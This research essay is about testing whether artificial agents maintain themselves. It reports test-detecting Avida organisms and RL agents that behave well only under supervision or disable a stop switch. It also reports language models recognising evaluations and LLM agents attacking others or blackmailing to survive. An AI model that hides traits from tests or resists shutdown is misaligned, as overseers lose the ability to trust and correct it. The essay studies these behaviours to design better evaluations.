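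A population can evolve speed and robustness at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ofria therefore tried to stop replication rates from improving. Lehman and colleagues describe his procedure:

1. The system paused whenever a mutation occurred.
2. It ran the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated.
3. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.
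4. Otherwise, the mutant stayed in the population.

Replication rates stayed constant at first but then began to rise. Ofria eventually discovered that he was giving the organisms the same input numbers in every test. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. They passed the test because their measured rate was zero, but in the main population they went on replicating faster than their ancestors had.

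In the slightly different earlier account in Discover, the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test. Either response would get past the filter, which deleted only mutants that were too fast. An organism that stops processing numbers loses its speed bonus, and one that stops replicating looks dead. Comparing the test results with the main population could have exposed the organisms that stopped replicating. Some mutants really are sterile, but the test must be faulty if many mutants score zero in it and then multiply in the population.

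An evolved program can also exploit a test without behaving differently during it. Lehman and colleagues describe how evolution, used to repair a faulty sorting program, produced one that always returned an empty list. The tests checked only that the output was in order, and an empty list counted as ordered. Anyone who used that program would notice the fault at once. Ofria's organisms were harder to catch because the problem showed only when he compared their behaviour in the two environments.

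### Why matching the inputs helped only in part

Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test by not performing it there. If it passed, it could use the task to replicate faster in the main population.

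Let $r$ be the probability that an organism shows a trait in one test. The probability that it passes $m$ independent tests without showing the trait is

$$(1-r)^m$$

| Probability of showing the trait in a test | Passes one test | Passes five tests | Tests needed to bring the chance of passing below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 59% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 95% | 299 |

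Five tests therefore catch most organisms that show the trait half the time, but miss most of those that show it one time in ten. In Avida, the traits that are hardest to catch may matter least, because an organism that seldom performs a task also gains less speed from it. Rare traits can matter more in settings where a single failure is fatal.

Repeated testing is also less effective against a large population than against one organism. Suppose 100 mutants each perform a task half the time, and each takes five tests. The probability that at least one passes all five is

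$$1 - (1 - 0.5^5)^{100} \approx 0.96$$

Ofria's system tested organisms only when they mutated, so if a mutant passed, its exact copies were never tested. A single lucky pass could therefore start a faster lineage.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. An organism might perform a task for some input numbers and not others, in which case random inputs would make its behaviour look random. Five tests with the same numbers would then all give the same result and count as only one test.

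Repeating a test doesn't help if the organism can recognise it. Let $r_T$ be the probability that the organism shows the trait in a test, and $r_L$ the probability that it shows the trait in a comparable stretch of ordinary life. If an organism always stops when it reads the test numbers, $r_T = 0$ even though $r_L$ may be 1, so it passes any number of tests. Further tests reveal much only after the test has been matched to ordinary life, which raises $r_T$ towards $r_L$.

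### Measuring speed in the live population

Ofria finally solved the problem without the isolated test, by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms could no longer evade detection by replicating slowly only during a test, because he was now measuring their actual reproduction. Performing a task half the time no longer helped either, since any gain in speed would appear in the lineage's record.

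A live measurement takes time, so a fast mutant may reproduce before there is enough evidence to remove it, whereas the isolated test could stop it before it entered the population. The system also has to keep a record of every lineage. Replication times vary by chance, so a strict limit will delete some organisms that are no faster than their ancestors. Wrongly deleting 1 per cent of a population of 10,000 removes 100 organisms in each round, which may itself affect what evolves.

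If a looser limit allows each organism to be 2 per cent faster than its parent, speed can double in 35 steps, because $1.02^{35} \approx 2$. Comparing each organism with a distant ancestor instead prevents this. It also lets a lineage regain speed that it lost to a harmful mutation, which a strict comparison with the parent would forbid.

Ofria could rely on observation because he wanted to control how fast the organisms replicated in ordinary life. A test of self-maintenance also needs perturbations, which the researcher has to introduce without making the test easy for the agent to detect.

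### Selection without any intention to deceive

*Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) presents Ofria's Avida organisms as a real example of a "treacherous turn". The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this term for an AI that behaves well during tests because it expects to achieve its own aims later, once people can no longer stop it. Muehlhauser defines the term by behaviour, as a system learning to detect tests, hiding an unwanted property during them and showing it at other times. The organisms fit that definition, but nothing in the case suggests that they had aims or expectations.

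Selection is enough to explain what happened. Suppose that 1,000 mutants would all replicate faster than their parents in the main population, and that one of them happens to stop replicating when it receives the test numbers. The filter deletes the other 999. The remaining mutant passes, and its descendants inherit both its speed and its response to the numbers. It can do this without any concept of a test, as long as a difference in its inputs changes its behavior.

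*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) reports the same pattern in a world with only three states. In the first state, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but one time in ten it goes to the other place. It can then complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either place. When the agent enters the real state, a supervisor first simulates what the agent's policy would do in the simulated state. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, for a reward of −3.

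They trained four learning algorithms 100 times each, and each algorithm reached the same policy every time. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs, without discounting.

| Policy | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor stops it | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor stops it | 0.6 |
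| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes the task | Completes the task | 1.8 |

The algorithms differ in how they attribute the reward lost when the supervisor intervenes. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from what happens when the agent actually carries it out. When the supervisor replaces exploiting with aborting, the loss counts against aborting, so exploiting still has the highest estimated value. The evolution strategy compares the total rewards of whole policies. A policy that exploits the flaw in simulation loses reward, whichever action caused the loss, so the search moves towards policies that behave well in simulation. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents trained by Q-learning arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

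The evolution strategy's result depends on the agent being able to tell the simulated state from the real one. If the two looked identical, the agent would have to exploit the flaw with the same probability $e$ in both. Its expected reward after entering the real state would then be

$$-3e + (1-e)(2+e) = 2 - 4e - e^2$$

This is highest at $e = 0$, so the best policy would be to complete the task honestly. The heavy penalty for aborting also matters. In Avida, the filter's penalty was the loss of one mutant, and others with the same trait could still pass. This may be why matching the inputs was not enough.

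Langlois and Everitt's other experiments show that an agent that learns to protect its own body may also learn to prevent a supervisor from stopping it. In one small world, the agent could drink whisky for a little extra reward, but many of its later actions would then be random. In another, it could disable a switch that a supervisor might use to stop it. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky but left the switch alone, while those trained with the evolution strategy and Empirical Sarsa avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An algorithm that took account of later interference with the agent's actions did so whether the whisky or a supervisor caused it. Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can sometimes get the right behaviour in both worlds by treating the two kinds of interference differently during learning.

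Selection can favour a response to tests only if tests recur and their results affect which agents survive or how they learn. A frozen agent that meets a new perturbation once has had no chance to adapt to that test, although it may still react to a cue it learned from similar tests. This is another reason to keep the final tests out of the search that produces the agents.

### Making a test resemble ordinary life

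To resemble ordinary life, a test's inputs must match it in sequence as well as on average, because an agent could recognise a fixed test by common values in an uncommon order. Other possible cues are the agent's starting energy, the absence of neighbours, the length of the episode and, for an agent with memory, a blank memory. The researcher can avoid several of these cues by starting each test from an agent's complete state, including its memory, at a random moment in an ordinary run.

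Fixed inputs make a comparison fair. If a mutant and its parent receive different numbers, one may do better by luck. The researcher can keep the comparison fair without making the test recognisable by drawing new inputs for each comparison and giving the same ones to both.

Perturbations are harder to disguise because they are meant to be unusual. It helps to introduce them during the normal run. In the small food world, for example, the plant at A could move at a random step in the middle of the agent's life, with no reset before or after, so the agent would have no warning. However, the test could kill the agent, and in a shared world it would also affect the agent's neighbours. To protect the original agent and its neighbours, a tester can copy the entire simulated world and change only the copy while the original keeps running. Until the change, the agent in the copy can't distinguish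 it from ordinary life. Copying a large world for every test may take a lot of computation.

The number of tests should depend on how rare a failure the researcher needs to detect. If an agent stops regulating its energy in one test out of a hundred, the researcher needs about 300 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once. Each test needs fresh inputs and a new starting moment, or the results will not be independent.

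The researcher can check for remaining cues by training a classifier to tell recordings of tests from recordings of ordinary life. The recordings should cover everything the agent senses and does over periods of equal length, and the classifier's final score should come from recordings it did not train on. With equal numbers of each kind, guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

The best possible accuracy, $a$, limits how differently the agent can behave in tests. Suppose someone guesses "ordinary life" whenever a recording shows the trait and "test" whenever it does not. This simple rule is right with probability

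$$\tfrac{1}{2}r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r_T)$$

No rule can have accuracy above $a$, so $r_L - r_T \le 2a - 1$. If the best accuracy is 55 per cent, an agent that shows a trait in half of the ordinary recordings must show it in at least 40 per cent of the tests. Its chance of showing the trait in none of five independent tests is then at most $0.6^5$, or about 8 per cent.

A score near 50 per cent does not prove that there are no cues, because a trained classifier may fall short of the best possible accuracy. A high score may reflect a cue in the world, or the agent may be changing its surroundings by behaving differently. Recordings of a random null agent help to separate these two explanations, because its policy is the same everywhere and any systematic difference between its recordings must come from the tests themselves.

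Anthropic used a classifier to make scenarios more realistic in Petri, a tool for testing language models. With either the classifier or manual rewriting of the scenarios, models recognised less often that they were being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz highlights a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that the language model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI had already cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

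## Survival claims about language-model agents

Some artificial life researchers now build agents on language models, which have already been trained on a great deal of text about staying alive. Najarro and colleagues divide these projects into simulations and "Artificial Life in the wild", where agents deal with real people and real money. Researchers have reported lifelike survival behaviour in both.

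### The Sugarscape-style study

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents into a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents competing for food. The grid has 30 by 30 cells, and each agent sees a 5-by-5 patch around itself. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to reproduce, and it gains 50 when it reaches a food source. Agents can also send messages, give energy away, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

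The prompt contained no instruction to survive, but it included the rules that an agent whose energy dropped below zero would "die" and that agents could "attack and kill" others. At every step it also listed the agent's energy, its descendants and its age in "steps survived".

A population of GPT-4o-mini agents grew exponentially for 200 steps with few deaths where food was plentiful. This is weak evidence that the agents regulated their energy, because one food source provides enough energy for 25 moves, and an agent that walked to the nearest food whatever its energy level might do equally well. The agents' written reasoning doesn't establish whether they regulated their energy either. In one published example, an agent with 343 units of energy wrote about optimising how it gathered resources, then stayed where it was. Its last three memories were nearly identical.

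Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food. An agent that stands still lasts about 20 steps, and killing the other one at once roughly doubles that. In a separate test, they told a single agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps, either along a safe path or across poison that the prompt described as deadly.

| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Followed the task, safe path | Followed the task, poison |
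|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of standard trials. If agents were scored by lifetime, those that killed would rank above those that shared, although neither kind could find food.

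The "game" prompt added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less because it no longer took the threat as real, which would mean its earlier attacks reflected a survival instinct. But the result would be the same if the model only associates different words with different behaviour. The percentages fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. If the added sentence had no effect, a difference that large would occur about 8 per cent of the time. The paper's text also reverses its table's result for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

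In the poison test, agents that followed the task advanced about 7 cells through the poison, compared with about 14 on the safe path, so the poison may have killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, an agent pursuing only the treasure would also have reason to refuse to cross. A better test would use a poison that kills the agent only after it has delivered the treasure.

Masumori and Ikegami call their results evidence of "genuine survival instincts", which they attribute to the survival-oriented reasoning in human writing. They leave open whether the models form their own goals or match patterns.

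The study compared the agents' movements with a random walk, but a simple forager would have been a more useful null agent. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison of this kind. It placed 25 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents with different personalities in a desert where each agent loses water at every step. A program with perfect navigation and no language model survived all 300 steps. In the mildest condition, the agents together needed 25 units of water per step and the source supplied about 37, yet only 3 of the 25 survived in the run that the paper tabulates. In the matching runs where each agent lost 2 or 3 units per step, there was too little water for everyone and all 25 died, although at least one agent survived these harsher conditions in another run. The agents wrote at length about their fears and principles but were not good at finding water.

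### OpenLife

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents memory, internet access and a budget, and ran them for about twelve weeks. The agents used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model call cost money, and an agent that ran out counted as dead.

The agents began with a fixed balance of 600 dollars, and none earned enough to keep going before it ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid a "basic income" of 15 dollars a day. In mid-June a stranger paid 5 dollars, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of essays that an agent called sami had compiled and published. This was the first money any of the agents had earned on its own. People also created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for.

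Lifetime is therefore weak evidence of self-maintenance here. While the balance was fixed, an agent that never called its model would have outlived all the others. Once the allowance began, an idle agent could last as long as the payments did, so OpenLife does not meet the condition that survival must depend on the agent's own activity. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that the agents do not sustain themselves and do not claim to have created artificial life.

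Some signs suggest that the agents responded to their condition. Early on, a timer woke sami every five minutes, and most of its daily budget went on waking and going back to sleep. In this first crisis, the researchers, rather than sami, saved money by lengthening the interval, and sami rewrote its description of itself as a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". Later the agents could set the interval themselves. An agent that lengthened it when money was short and shortened it when money came in would be regulating its budget, and the logs could be checked for this pattern.

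The agents also wanted a way to distinguish a truly autonomous agent from a person typing prompts and passing off the output as an agent's. Sami proposed a proof of life in three parts, which the others adopted:

1. a credential for getting through an authentication gateway without help;
2. a continuous record of running on its own budget;
3. signatures from established agents that recognise it as the same continuing peer.

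This is a reasonable test of identity, but an agent living entirely on an allowance could pass it. The budget record shows that money was available but not who earned it. sami considered the signatures the hardest part to forge, but they are only as reliable as the agents that sign.

Conversation kept the group active when one agent went quiet, but Masumori and colleagues observed that it could also turn into loops in which messages prompted more messages. Judged by message count, such a loop would look like a lively society. Unlike a trivial survival loop, it brings death closer, because every reply costs money. The researchers also counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had posted in the previous 15 minutes. Under that rule, every message from a script that posted once an hour in an otherwise empty channel would count as spontaneous.

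### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

An agent that seems to be trying to survive may be regulating its own condition, imitating stories, reacting to the prompt or relying on help from the experimenters. More than one of these explanations can be true at once.

| Explanation | Test | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation of its own condition | Add an energy display that has no effect | The agent learns to ignore the display |
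| Imitation of survival stories | Rename the resources, or invert their meanings | Behaviour fades, or follows the words instead of the effects |
| Response to the prompt | Change a sentence and leave the world alone | Behaviour changes although the agent's condition has not |
| Support from the experimenters | Withdraw the money and repairs | The agent soon stops running |

**Prompt wording.** The "game" sentence was a small test of this explanation. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a much larger one with eight models and 5,760 votes. The agents shared a fishery and voted on a law that would permanently remove one of them. When the fishery could not feed everyone, agents accepted their own removal 34 per cent of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and adding one about self-interest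 cut it to 2.5 per cent. Rehm concludes that the agents have almost no stable disposition towards sacrifice.

Scarcity also had an effect: even with no added sentence, acceptance rose from 4 per cent when fish were plentiful to 34 per cent under the worst scarcity. The agents became more willing to go as conditions worsened, which is the reverse of a survival instinct. *OpenLife* also changed the wording, deleting a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation and telling the agents that they were artificial life. Spontaneous activity then climbed steeply, but other changes happened around the same time, so the researchers could not isolate the cause.

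The most direct way to test whether language models imitate self-preservation from their training text is to change that text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch and gave them multiple-choice dilemmas. In some, the tempting wrong answer was self-preservation. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the wrong answer 45 per cent of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31 per cent, and adding stories of well-behaved AI to the ordinary text reduced it to 9 per cent. Anthropic similarly blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation for its model Claude's use of blackmail in a test (The Next Web, 2026).

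These results show that stories about AI can shape such choices. Masumori and Ikegami's hypothesis is broader because it concerns everything people have written about survival. Filtering out all that writing would remove much of literature and biology, so changing the test world is more practical.

Renaming resources can cause new problems, depending on the labels chosen. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, tried three kinds of label in a game about opening locked doors. With invented words such as "mifkand", Claude Opus made up a fantasy game with magical objects. Random strings were so hard to keep track of that it solved none of 40 games. Single letters worked best: it solved 26 games and invented no rules. A survival test could likewise call its food "k" and its poison "x", and replace "die" with a plain statement that the run ends.

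Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEnv*, built worlds with inverted meanings, in which poison restores health and water reduces it. An agent that regulates its health should learn to take the poison, while one that relies on the words' usual meanings should keep drinking the water. Models scored higher in the inverted worlds than in the ordinary ones, apparently because the inverted worlds were simpler. When the researchers inverted only the display in three other worlds, leaving the rules unchanged, scores fell by 68.8 per cent.

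But a low score does not prove imitation. In one of these worlds, walls and open floor swapped appearances. The agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, worked this out after walking through an apparent wall, but still never found the treasure. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) similarly reports that in games with undisclosed, counterintuitive rules, agents learn the rules but struggle to build strategies from them. Researchers should therefore also check that the agent can reach an ordinary goal in the inverted world. Current models may well manage this, since *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) finds that, with good supporting software, they perform well in the unfamiliar game worlds of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

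Clamping the energy reading shows whether an agent uses it, but a language model may react to any falling number labelled "energy", whether or not the number affects it. Adding a second number can test for this. Suppose the agent sees two numbers, A and B, which fall at the same rate and have separate refills. The agent slows down when A is low, and the run ends when A reaches zero. A low B has no effect. An agent that regulates its condition should soon stop collecting refills for B, while one that keeps refilling both is only responding to falling numbers.

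*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (2026) includes a simpler control of this kind, a body signal that never changes, but its agent is not a language model. Neither the Sugarscape-style study nor *OpenLife* reports such a test. Some evidence suggests that survival behaviour does not always depend on need. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), which used a neutral prompt, some models committed up to 36 ethical transgressions in a single simulation even when resources were abundant.

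OpenLife's first weeks in effect tested the agents without an income, and they failed. A fuller test would reduce the allowance in steps, stop the repairs, and run an idle agent and a low-spending script on the same budget for comparison. Agents that cut their spending before the money ran out would show some regulation, even if they never earned enough to support themselves.

### Why a familiar world is hard to hide

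A test world hidden from an agent's designer can still appear in the training data of the agent's language model, which weakens the test. Sugarscape has been in print since 1996, and a model trained on descriptions of it may repeat good tactics instead of working them out from what it senses. The same problem affects Voyager, a language-model agent that explores the game Minecraft. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues point out that its model already contained the basics of Minecraft, so it did not need to discover, for example, that zombies drop rotten flesh.

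A model may recognise a familiar world by its rules even when the names have been changed. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, disguised a well-known block-stacking puzzle in 15 ways, for example by calling "pick up" "attack". The model QwQ-32B solved 96 per cent of the ordinary puzzles and between 5 and 47 per cent of the disguised ones, depending on the words used. When the names were random strings, it recognised the puzzle, translated the strings back into the usual actions, and reasoned for about 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that the model's training data contained a disguised version of the puzzle.

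Publishing a test can spoil it for later models. When an evaluator releases retired worlds so that outsiders can check them, the next model may train on them and on any discussion of how to pass. An agent with internet access can find this material without new training. OpenLife did not hide its purpose, and several agents came across it and discussed it.

The best protection is to write new rules, not just new names, after the model's training data cutoff, and to keep the program that generates them private. Before the test, a researcher can show a separate copy of the model the opening observations and ask it to predict rules that those observations don't reveal. If its predictions are much better than chance, the world is not new to it. Writing new rules works in a simulation, but an agent in the open world has to deal with real money and real websites, whose names and rules a researcher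 cannot change.

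## What passing the tests does and does not show

When an agent passes a perturbation suite, the researcher usually wants to conclude that it maintains itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. In every test world, the agent kept its essential variables within bounds or brought them back, while an idle policy in the same body died.
2. If the agent did this in the test worlds, it would also do it in nearly all the conditions that the claim covers.
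3. An agent can do this only if it adjusts its activity to its own condition.
4. Therefore, the agent maintains itself in nearly all of those conditions.

The researcher can check premise 1 against the records if they contain the variables themselves and not just the agent's signals of them. Premise 2 depends on statistics, and premise 3 depends on what else could produce the same behaviour.

### From the test worlds to the full range

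The arithmetic is the same as for repeated tests of an Avida organism. If a loop fails in a share $p$ of worlds, $n$ independent draws catch it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an agent fails in 5 per cent of worlds, testing it in 59 randomly drawn worlds gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails in one world in a thousand, the same chance requires 2,995 worlds.

The formula also gives an upper limit for the failure rate of an agent that passes. An agent that fails in 1 per cent of worlds has about a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300 tests, so passing all 300 is good evidence that the true rate is no higher than 1 per cent. If the agent fails once in 300 tests, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

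The draws must be independent. If the 300 worlds come from ten maps with 30 random seeds each, and the agent's success depends only on the map, there are only ten independent draws, and the limit rises to 26 per cent. Even a true failure rate of 1 per cent may be too high for an agent to live long. An agent that meets 100 changes, each with a 1 per cent chance of killing it, has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all.

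The limit also applies only to the distribution that the researcher drew from, which may differ from the target distribution, meaning the conditions that the claim covers. Suppose that one kind of drought makes up 0.1 per cent of the test distribution but 10 per cent of the target, and that the agent always dies in it. A suite of 300 test worlds has a 74 per cent chance of containing no such drought, yet the agent will fail in at least 10 per cent of the target conditions. If no world is more than $w$ times as common in the target as in the tests, the failure rate in the target is at most $w$ times the rate in the tests. No such $w$ exists if the target includes worlds that the generator never produces. Drawing more test worlds does not help in that case, or if the agent recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

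### What low regret requires

Premise 3 would be easier to defend if an agent could cope with many changes only by knowing about the world. The law of requisite variety limits what a fixed response can achieve, but it does not specify what a successful agent must know. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a result that comes closer to establishing this.

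They describe the world as a causal Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each value given its causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. A shift fixes a variable, changes its values by a rule that ignores the other variables, or chooses at random among such changes. The agent is told which shift has occurred and returns a policy for it. Its regret is the best possible expected utility minus its own.

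If the agent has no regret under any of these shifts, then in almost all such worlds, someone who knows the variables and the utility function can work out the whole causal network upstream of the utility from the agent's policies. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstructed network has errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

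The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that a forager must go either to a valley or to a hill, and that food worth 1 is at only one of them. In a drought, the food is in the valley with an unknown probability $P$, which is above one half. The experimenter imposes a drought with probability $q$ and otherwise puts the food on the hill. The expected utilities are

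$$\text{valley: } qP \qquad \text{hill: } q(1-P) + (1-q) = 1 - qP$$

These are equal when $q = 1/(2P)$. If the forager switches from the hill to the valley at $q = 5/7$, then $P$ must be 0.7. A similar experiment in wet weather might put the probability of food in the valley at 0.1. The two probabilities differ, so the weather affects where the food is. The experimenter has found this causal link by observing only the forager's choices. These probabilities come from a worked example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). The full proof isolates one unknown at a time, starting with the direct causes of the utility and working back to their causes.

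The theorem concerns the information in the policy. A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that the term "world model" suggests a part that the agent consults when it makes decisions, whereas the theorem only guarantees that an outsider could reconstruct such a model from the agent's behaviour.

### Whether a survival world fits the theorem

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not change anything in the environment that affects its utility. This suits a program that classifies images, but not a forager, because eating a plant affects where the next meal will come from. Richens and Everitt expected the proof to work without this assumption, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) showed that it does. The proof in the workshop version instead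 requires the investigator to know the variables and the immediate effects of the decision, which is easy in a simulator. It also requires the agent to choose the best policy under every mixture of shifts, which no finite suite of tests can establish.

The theorem also assumes that no single policy is best under all shifts. Researchers can partly check this in survival tests by running null agents. If a blind tour does as well as possible in every world in the suite, an agent can succeed there without a causal model, and the theorem does not apply.

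Passing a test also shows less than achieving low regret. The blind loop fails to make up lost energy, which would count as regret if the score were based on energy, but not if it were based on survival. When food is plentiful, many policies keep the agent alive equally well, so its choice among them reveals little.

Finally, a real forager has to find out for itself what has changed, whereas the agent in the theorem is told. Richens and Everitt reply that this makes their setting easier, since an agent that can cope without being told about a shift could also cope by ignoring the information. However, an agent that discovers a famine by going hungry has already done worse than one that was told, so its regret may be too large for the theorem to imply much.

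### Agents that act over many steps

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue goals through a series of actions. Each action leads to a new state with a fixed probability, and a goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals or a choice among such sequences. The agent has to achieve every goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. An investigator can then estimate the probability $P$ of any transition from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

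$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 51$ gives an estimate within about 0.11 of the truth. The estimate improves as the agent manages longer goals.

The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent switches its choice. Suppose that a patch has ripe food on 30 per cent of visits. The investigator asks the agent to visit it 50 times and to bet, by its first action, on whether it will find ripe food more than $k$ times or at most $k$ times. A perfect agent bets on "more" up to $k = 14$ and on "at most" from $k = 15$, which reveals a probability of about 15/50. No similar method works for an agent that is only good at reaching goals in a single step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not know the transition probabilities.

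They also tested the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model's average error was still low and fell as the agents handled longer goals.

This work allows actions to change the world, but it applies poorly to survival in other ways. It assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, which is false if death is irreversible. It also requires success at many goals, whereas a survival test has only one. An agent might survive well without being able to bet on ripe patches. Finally, it assumes the world's rules stay fixed, although Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new worlds takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

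Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their world. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent whose actions depend only on its current state and goal will always do badly at some sufficiently long goal. It therefore certifies the agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. For a transition that happens half the time, with $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the error is at most about 0.025. So an agent can know accurately how one patch regrows and be wrong about the rest of its world.

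Together these theorems give premise 3 some support, because an agent that does nearly as well as possible under a wide range of shifts must contain some information about its world. They do not establish the premise for an agent that has only survived a few hundred tests.

### The lookup-table argument

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that no behavioural test can guarantee intelligence. He imagined a machine for holding an hour's typed conversation. Its programmers list every conversation that fits into an hour and in which the machine's side is sensible. The machine finds an entry that matches the conversation so far and types the next sentence. Block held that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He extended the argument to robots, and it applies to survival tests as follows:

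1. If a test has a maximum length and the agent's sensors have a finite number of readings, there are finitely many sequences of readings that the agent could receive.
2. A designer could choose a good action for each sequence in advance and store it in a table.
3. An agent that only looked up its actions would pass every test of that length.
4. Looking up actions is not the ability that the test was meant to detect.

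One objection is that nobody could build the table. Block considers an estimate of $10^{1500}$ strings for an hour of conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe. An agent with ten possible readings per step could receive $10^{300}$ different sequences in 300 steps. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence. But a researcher who has tested an agent is making a claim about that agent, and a network with a few thousand weights cannot contain such a table. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) similarly argues that, for agents in general, a lookup table is practical only in fairly simple environments and gives little help with inputs it does not cover.

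A complete table would be too large to build, but a simple rule could work just as well. The blind tour of the food world, for example, has only three moves and still works in many variations of that world. A partial table can also pass if its designer knows which worlds are in the test suite. The size argument is therefore strongest when the test worlds are numerous, hidden from the designer, and hard for any simple routine.

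Premise 4 of the lookup-table argument is also doubtful when the ability is self-maintenance. The food world has three plants, ten energy levels and eight combinations of ripe and unripe plants. If we ignore the steps between cells, a complete table for the forager would have only 3 × 10 × 8 = 240 entries. An agent that used it would look for food when its energy was low and stay put when its energy was high. It would meet the working standard of self-maintenance as well as the original forager does, because that standard concerns only what an agent does.

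McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, defends a similar view of intelligence. A programmer could produce Block's table by automatically transforming a program that models a mind, without anyone thinking up the answers. McDermott argues that we should then credit the table with whatever mental states we credit to the original program. Block could still insist that intelligence requires the right kind of processing. There is less reason to insist on this for regulation, since a thermostat needs very little processing.

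### Evidence from inside the agent

Behavioural tests leave some doubt, so a researcher could also look inside the agent by training a probe, a small program that estimates the agent's energy from its network activity. If the probe succeeds, the researcher can alter the activity to resemble a state of low energy and see whether the agent starts to forage. The alteration is necessary because a network can carry information about energy without using it.

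Richens and colleagues note that probes can find knowledge that does not show in an agent's behaviour, for instance when the agent understands its world but plans badly. They also warn that it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent or in the probe.

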